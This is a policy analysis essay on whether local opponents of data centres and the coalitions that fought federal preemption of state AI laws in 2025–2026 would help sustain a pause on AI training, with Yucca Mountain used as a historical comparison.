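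The Act takes some powers from states, as its critics say, but leaves the most important local ones alone. Towns and counties can still refuse to rezone land for a data centre, and state and local governments can still pass moratoriums. The shorter deadlines for lawsuits could hurt opponents more than the loss of state powers. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) gives the new limit as 150 days, down from five years. A group that forms only when construction starts might already be too late to challenge a federal permit.

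Federal land is the main exception to the local veto. After Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data centre in the summer of 2026, the federal Bureau of Land Management tried to let the developer build on a federal site next to the town. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (2026) predicts that the Act will make such projects harder to fight in Utah. Projects on federal land are rare so far. Conservation groups have found only 17 applications to build on the bureau's land, and many federal sites would need power lines and roads that could cost as much as the data centre.

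### The building or the AI

Whether these groups would help to defend an AI pause depends partly on why they object, and their complaints are mostly about the data centres themselves rather than AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, says that rural voters had connected tax breaks for data centres with "the same people who are closing our schools", a complaint that would apply equally well to a subsidised car factory.

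National organisations, such as the office workers' union, are more likely than local groups to object to both data centres and AI. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) recommends moratoriums on data centres alongside protection from the harms of AI.

A survey of 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how far the two concerns overlap. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The two groups add up to more than everyone, so some people must belong to both:

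61% + 68% − 100% = 29%.

At least 29 per cent of adults therefore both oppose a local data centre and want more regulation of AI. That is almost half of the opponents, and the true share could be anywhere from there up to all of them. But people who want AI regulated may oppose a data centre for other reasons, and the trend suggests that most opponents do. Opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 percentage points in four months, while the share wanting more regulation of AI had not changed. If growing fear of AI had turned people against data centres, both numbers should have gone up.

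Another possible explanation is that people who already distrusted AI may only just have learned that it needs data centres, and that they could stop one. Opposition was also highest among younger adults, who are less likely to own a house that could lose value but more likely to be looking for a first job. So AI probably matters to many opponents, but as an extra reason to reject a building they wouldn't want anyway.

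### What a pause would do to the neighbours

If a training-only pause led AI companies to cancel their planned data centres, the neighbours would have what they wanted, and most of their groups would have little reason to keep meeting. If construction continued, because companies needed more computers to run existing models, the groups would survive. But a data centre is just as loud running an old model as training a new one, so they would have no particular reason to care whether the pause held.

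A shelved project is more promising. If the pause stopped construction, the developer might keep the land and wait. The neighbours would know that repeal could restart construction, so their stake in the pause would be as concentrated as their stake in the original fight. But a local ban would protect them better and be much easier to get, because they could ask a five-member board to rezone the land instead of trying to influence Congress every year.

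Many neighbours might also accept compensation. The 106 projects in the monitoring group's count were worth an average of about $1.9 billion. Paying all 400 owners in the earlier example $30,000 each would cost $12 million, or about 0.6 per cent of that average. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expects developers to offer more roads, schools, ballparks and hospital improvements, which residents can see and credit to the project. Amazon has already stopped using non-disclosure agreements for pending projects. Some neighbours will refuse any offer, especially if they distrust the developer or fear for their water, but the industry can afford to compensate the rest generously.

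### Nevada and Yucca Mountain

Some local opposition has lasted far longer than a five-year pause would. In 1982 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to find somewhere to bury the waste from nuclear power plants. The department narrowed the search to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington. Then, in December 1987, Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill".

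It also offered Nevada compensation of $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada refused. In 1989 it banned storing the waste in the state, and in 2000 it denied the project a permanent water supply. Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the site in 2002, as the 1982 law allowed, but Congress overrode the veto within three months. Nevada kept suing, and when the department applied for a licence in 2008, the state filed 229 objections.

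By then Nevada's Harry Reid was majority leader in the Senate. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year, after the government had spent about $15 billion on it. In his first term, President Trump asked for money to restart licensing, but Congress refused and he gave up in 2020. But Congress never repealed the 1987 law, so it would have been risky for Nevada to stop monitoring the project.

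This constant threat of revival gave Nevadans a reason to stay interested, but the state government led most of the opposition. In 1985 it had set up an Agency for Nuclear Projects, whose staff had no other job and could read thousands of pages of technical documents whether or not the project was in the news. Some of the agency's money came from the federal government, which was therefore a patron of its own opponent. Nye County, where the mountain is, was much more willing to accept the repository, partly because of the jobs, so the nearest neighbours might well have settled if the decision had been theirs.

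Few data centre fights have a lasting threat or a permanent state office to sustain them. The one possible site for nuclear waste stayed under threat for decades, whereas each data centre eventually opens or goes somewhere else. A permanent state office overseeing data centres could keep the opposition going after local groups dissolve, and the new governors might set one up. But they would have to resist their own building trades unions, and the office would monitor power lines and water permits rather than training runs.

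Nevada's opposition was also never about nuclear power itself. Its leaders mostly argued for leaving the waste at the reactors that had produced it, and those reactors kept running. But a 1976 California law banned new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Nevada helped keep that ban in force by keeping Yucca Mountain closed, though few Nevadans intended this.

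A pause could draw on the neighbours of data centres in the same way if the law banned new data centres for as long as the pause lasted, because neighbours who liked the quiet would then have a reason to defend the pause. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium would instead end once Congress passed an AI safety law, which would give those neighbours a reason to hope that Congress never passed one.

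## What happened when these groups faced the AI industry

Most of these groups have already opposed the AI industry at the same time, and often together. Starting in May 2025, they fought repeated attempts in Washington to override state AI laws. In 2026 two networks of super PACs, one for light regulation and one for stricter rules, spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to Congress. Neither contest was about a pause, but the fight over state laws recurred over eighteen months, so it gives some idea of which groups will keep opposing the same threat.

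### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters called this a moratorium, though it would have applied only to the laws and not to AI development. It was an unusual form of preemption because Congress had no general AI rules to replace the state laws.

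AI companies complained that every state might write different rules. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Sam Altman told a Senate hearing it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of them. The regulatory ban was a small part of a huge bill that Republican leaders were determined to pass. In textbook client politics, organised groups put such clauses in bills like this.

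The AI preemption measure didn't stay hidden for long. By 19 May more than 140 organisations had signed a letter against it, according to *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) by Demand Progress, the left-leaning campaign group that gathered the signatures. Two days later Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, announced another letter from 77 organisations, which it had led with the AI safety group Encode and two groups that work for children and young people.

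Most of the opponents had state laws they wanted to keep or hoped to win. The Transportation Trades Department's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* explains that the AFL-CIO and 29 national unions wanted to protect workers. The music industry was defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Child-safety campaigners also opposed the clause. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that it would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity".

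State officials were defending their own power to make laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. By then, states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing federal broadband money from a $42 billion programme under the Senate's version.

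At the end of June Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, tried to divide these opponents. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. This would have given the child-safety groups and the music industry much of what they wanted, but the unions and AI safety groups only a shorter moratorium. Critics said the exempt laws would still be unenforceable if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original.

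Blackburn backed out less than a day later. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* quotes her calling the wording "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole clause, and soon after 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

That margin makes the industry look weaker than it was. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and even the head of Common Sense Media thought the moratorium had looked capable of surviving a few hours earlier. Once it was going to lose, senators had little reason to vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Even if it had survived the Senate, it might have failed in the House. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that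 Marjorie Taylor Greene and other representatives were refusing to approve the final bill if it contained the clause.

The music industry probably had more influence than its size would suggest, because Cruz needed the support of Sen. Blackburn, who represented Nashville. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Blackburn's office, lists protecting musicians as one of her main reasons for opposing the moratorium. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the big record labels, thanked her and Cantwell for protecting "artists and rightsholders". But Cruz's offer had come close to working. If he had written exemptions that Blackburn trusted, she might have helped him pass a moratorium on everything else.

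### The attempts that followed

Preemption returned in November 2025, this time with open support from President Trump, who asked Congress to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). More than 250 organisations objected in a letter (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). NAAG, the national association of attorneys general, lists signatories from 36 states and other jurisdictions on a separate letter, and The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, reports another from more than 200 state legislators. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

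Nine days later Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may decide that keeping the law isn't worth a lawsuit or lost funding. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both suing, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the stricter original, so it never took effect.

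The third attempt in Congress to override state AI laws offered federal safety rules in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would also make the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

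States could still have regulated how people use those models, but they would have lost laws that matter to some of the groups. One is a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which copyright owners can use to look for signs that a company has copied their work.

Trahan had opposed preemption six months earlier, when she signed a letter asking congressional leaders not to freeze state laws, "least of all when there are no meaningful federal protections" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Her draft supplied some federal protections, so she may not have thought she was changing sides.

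More than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). In their letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026), the groups praise the draft's money for training workers but argue that Congress could fund the training without giving the industry a ban on state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.

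Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force.

| Attempt | What states would lose | Result |
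|---|---|---|
| Tax and spending bill, mid-2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Power over AI, with no strong federal rules in return | Republican leaders gave up |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and the cost of lawsuits | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Sponsors revised it |
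| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan proposed in November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Not law |

After the second defeat, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted that the industry would have to concede far more the next time, and it did, at least in Congress.

### Who came back each time

A broad coalition signed the November 2025 letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signatories include SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' and teachers' unions, parents' groups, local campaigns against data centres in Minnesota and Maryland, and several anti-nuclear groups. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote separately on behalf of all its unions, despite their split over data centres. AI safety groups were a small minority of the signatories. Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed, but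 PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute did not.

Many organisations took part more than once. Encode and Common Sense Media joined both fights in 2025. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Consumer Federation of America and Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and ethics in government, signed letters in November 2025 and again in June 2026. All of them existed before the moratorium and had staff who could take on another letter.

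But signing a letter is almost as easy for an organisation as signing a petition is for a person. EPIC's persistence is better evidence. It criticised the executive order the day after Trump signed it, and a White House plan for AI legislation the day it came out in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules could override parts of laws like Colorado's, and EPIC sent its objections within the month. Few members of the public will have heard of that policy statement, and defending a pause would require somebody to do similarly tedious reading.

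More than 140 groups signed Demand Progress's first letter, more than 250 signed the second, and more than 130 signed the third. Fewer may have signed the third only because a discussion draft seemed less urgent than a clause in a bill that was about to pass. But the June draft also threatened fewer groups, because states could still regulate the use of AI. Laws against copying a singer's voice and limits on surveillance at work would probably have survived. If that is why fewer groups signed, fewer may also defend a training-only pause, since repealing it would also change only what developers may build.

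State officials would be especially hard to recruit for a federal pause. Republican governors were valuable because Republican senators couldn't dismiss them as left-wing activists, and the governors had a concentrated interest in keeping their own powers. A pause would not give them any new powers, and some governors would want the data centres that it might cancel.

### Two networks of super PACs

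Leading the Future, the larger of the two election networks, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave it $25 million each. As Olson would expect, a few people with large stakes paid for much of a campaign that would benefit a whole industry.

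Public First began a few months later in order to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million |
| Other money | About $100 million at launch | $40 million from Anthropic to an allied nonprofit, none of it for elections |
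| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising an enormous fund, punishing candidates who want regulation and rewarding those who might not. Alex Bores was an obvious target because, as a New York state legislator, he had co-written the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law. In June 2026 he was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district.

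Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks on that race, about 42 per cent of what they spent on all the primaries. Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have spent $8 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. It might still consider the money well spent if other legislators are now afraid to write bills like the RAISE Act.

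Both networks spent much less after the primaries. By the end of October they had put $8.5 million into the general election, compared with $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, The Intercept found. Campaign finance experts told the publication that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

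The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

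### What the results mean

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Some people in the industry seem to agree. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But in the closest races, most of the Republicans that either network supported lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, and Graham might have lost without any help from the AI industry.

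Super PACs prefer to talk about their win rates, which they can inflate by sending small sums to politicians who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, uses Fairshake as an example. Its spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 per cent). About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates.

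The AI networks also put most of their general election money into safe seats, so their win rates would be misleading in the same way. But the money may not be wasted. Sledge suggests the networks want to buy a few friends in Congress who can stop regulation. A member with a safe seat may still be in office in the fourth year of a pause, when most voters have stopped paying attention.

Lobbying is steadier than election spending. In 2024, the year before the preemption fights began, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $720,000 and Meta $24.4 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their spending. Among the groups opposing the industry, charities that use the tax code's formula for lobbying limits can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Unions, trade associations and social welfare organisations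 have no such limit, but most of them also lobby on other subjects.

So far, the industry has also had much less at stake than it would under a pause. Preemption would have saved companies the trouble of complying with different state laws, while a pause could cost each leading company billions of dollars a year. Leading the Future's original $100 million was little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The companies could spend many times as much against a pause. Voters might still hold the money against the candidate it supports, as in South Carolina, but only as long as they are interested.

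### Anthropic's money

Some of the money supporting regulation comes from Anthropic, a company that a pause would stop from training its next models. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit allied with the Public First super PACs, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The $40 million total is five times what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on its 2026 advertising campaign ($8 million).

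Anthropic (2026) bars Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for policy work and ask other donors to fund its election work.

Anthropic asks for more regulation than most AI companies do. It wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules and "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that could cause a catastrophe. That power would apply to releasing a model, so a company could go on training stronger models while it waited for permission to sell them. A training-only pause would stop that training but let companies keep selling the models they already have.

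Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. A law that bound every American developer would address part of this objection, but not the worry about foreign rivals. In July, Anthropic called the lead that America and its allies have in AI "tenuous".

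Anthropic's position does not rule out supporting a pause, especially an international one. But if Public First Action campaigned for a pause that Anthropic opposed, the group could lose a donor that has given it $40 million. It would be safer to count this money as support for testing and transparency, which Anthropic has asked for, than as money for defending a pause.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

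In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration that many of these groups had agreed to sign. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote it at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has since gained the support of 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals, including Steve Bannon and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

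One of its 33 principles repeats the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Another would forbid AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Most of the rest are about AI that people already use. They call for labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, legal liability for developers and protection for children.

The signatories' own demands overlap with this only in places.

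| Signatory | What it usually asks for | Closest principles in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A prohibition on superintelligence | The same prohibition |
| American Federation of Teachers | AI safety rules | Independent safety standards; protection for children |
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and pay for digital replicas | Labels on AI-generated content |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Bargaining rights and limits on AI at work | Shared prosperity; democratic decisions about changes to work |

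The declaration gives people rights over personal data in training sets, but it includes no demand that AI companies pay for books or songs. It also leaves out data centres. These omissions probably made it easier to sign, since a principle on data centres would have divided the unions.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement. In it, the institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and endorses the headings of the declaration's five chapters. It then lists eight policies it wants, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and better training for workers, but not a ban on superintelligence. The institute also refuses to accept that AI adoption is inevitable, and it wants workers to help decide "when and how" companies develop the technology. A union leader who wanted to support a pause could cite this position.

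In return, the Future of Life Institute signed a letter, co-led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026)). Exchanges like this can hold a coalition together as long as no member has to make concessions. They don't show which of the 33 principles each signatory would give up to save the others.

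### Bootleggers without a Sunday

Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances of this kind. Yandle had worked on regulation for the US government, and he published the idea in 1983 to explain why so many rules cost more than necessary. He had at first assumed that regulators were making mistakes, but he came to think that the expensive version of a rule often survived because it protected somebody from competition.

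In Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can quietly spend some of their extra profit on the same politicians. The two groups don't need to speak to each other. Yandle later argued that regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it.

The bootleggers are loyal because their profit comes from the law. If a town council let one bar open on Sundays, the bootleggers would lose customers to it that week, so they have as much reason as the Baptists to watch for exemptions.

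The coalition against preemption also had both moral and material members. The bereaved parents had a moral motive, like the Baptists who wanted bars closed. The record labels had a material interest in laws like the ELVIS Act, because their business depends on famous voices. But hardly any of the material members would profit from a pause on training the way bootleggers profit from closed bars. An actor earns nothing extra when an AI company cancels a training run, and a newspaper might lose a licence fee.

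AI companies may be the most likely bootleggers. A limit on training would stop the leaders from advancing while weaker competitors caught up, so a company that was behind might quietly support it. It could provide money and expert lobbyists, and it would be quick to report a rival that cheated. But it would have less to gain once it had caught up, which might take only a year or two.

### Blocking a bill and defending a pause

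A coalition that can block bills would be very useful for keeping a pause in place, because Congress would have to pass a law to repeal it. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, though a budget bill like the one that carried the first moratorium needs only a majority. The same obstacles have stopped the coalition from getting federal rules of its own. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in September that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium on development because "we will lose our edge to China".

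The coalition's members would also need a reason to defend a pause. In the preemption fights, they were protecting state laws that many of them had campaigned for. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the groups that opposed the June draft assured Congress that they were not "against the technology" and argued that protecting people from harm earns the trust a new technology needs to succeed. Someone who believes that could easily accept strict rules on AI in place of a pause.

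A clever repeal bill would therefore offer strict rules in exchange for ending the pause. It could introduce audits, liability for developers, a fund for retraining workers and better protection for performers. Ending the pause would save the companies far more than these concessions would cost them, and many members of the coalition would get what they had asked for all along. The preemption bills moved in this direction after only two defeats, and Trahan, who had opposed the version in the defence bill, wrote the next one.

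The pause might also weaken without a repeal bill. The coalition could not vote down the executive order, and its victories in Congress did not save Colorado's law. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a regulator who granted waivers generously and seldom inspected anyone. Challenging that would take lawyers who knew the subject and had time to read every waiver. EPIC has done similar work on preemption, but it is a privacy group, and a waiver for a training run might not affect privacy.
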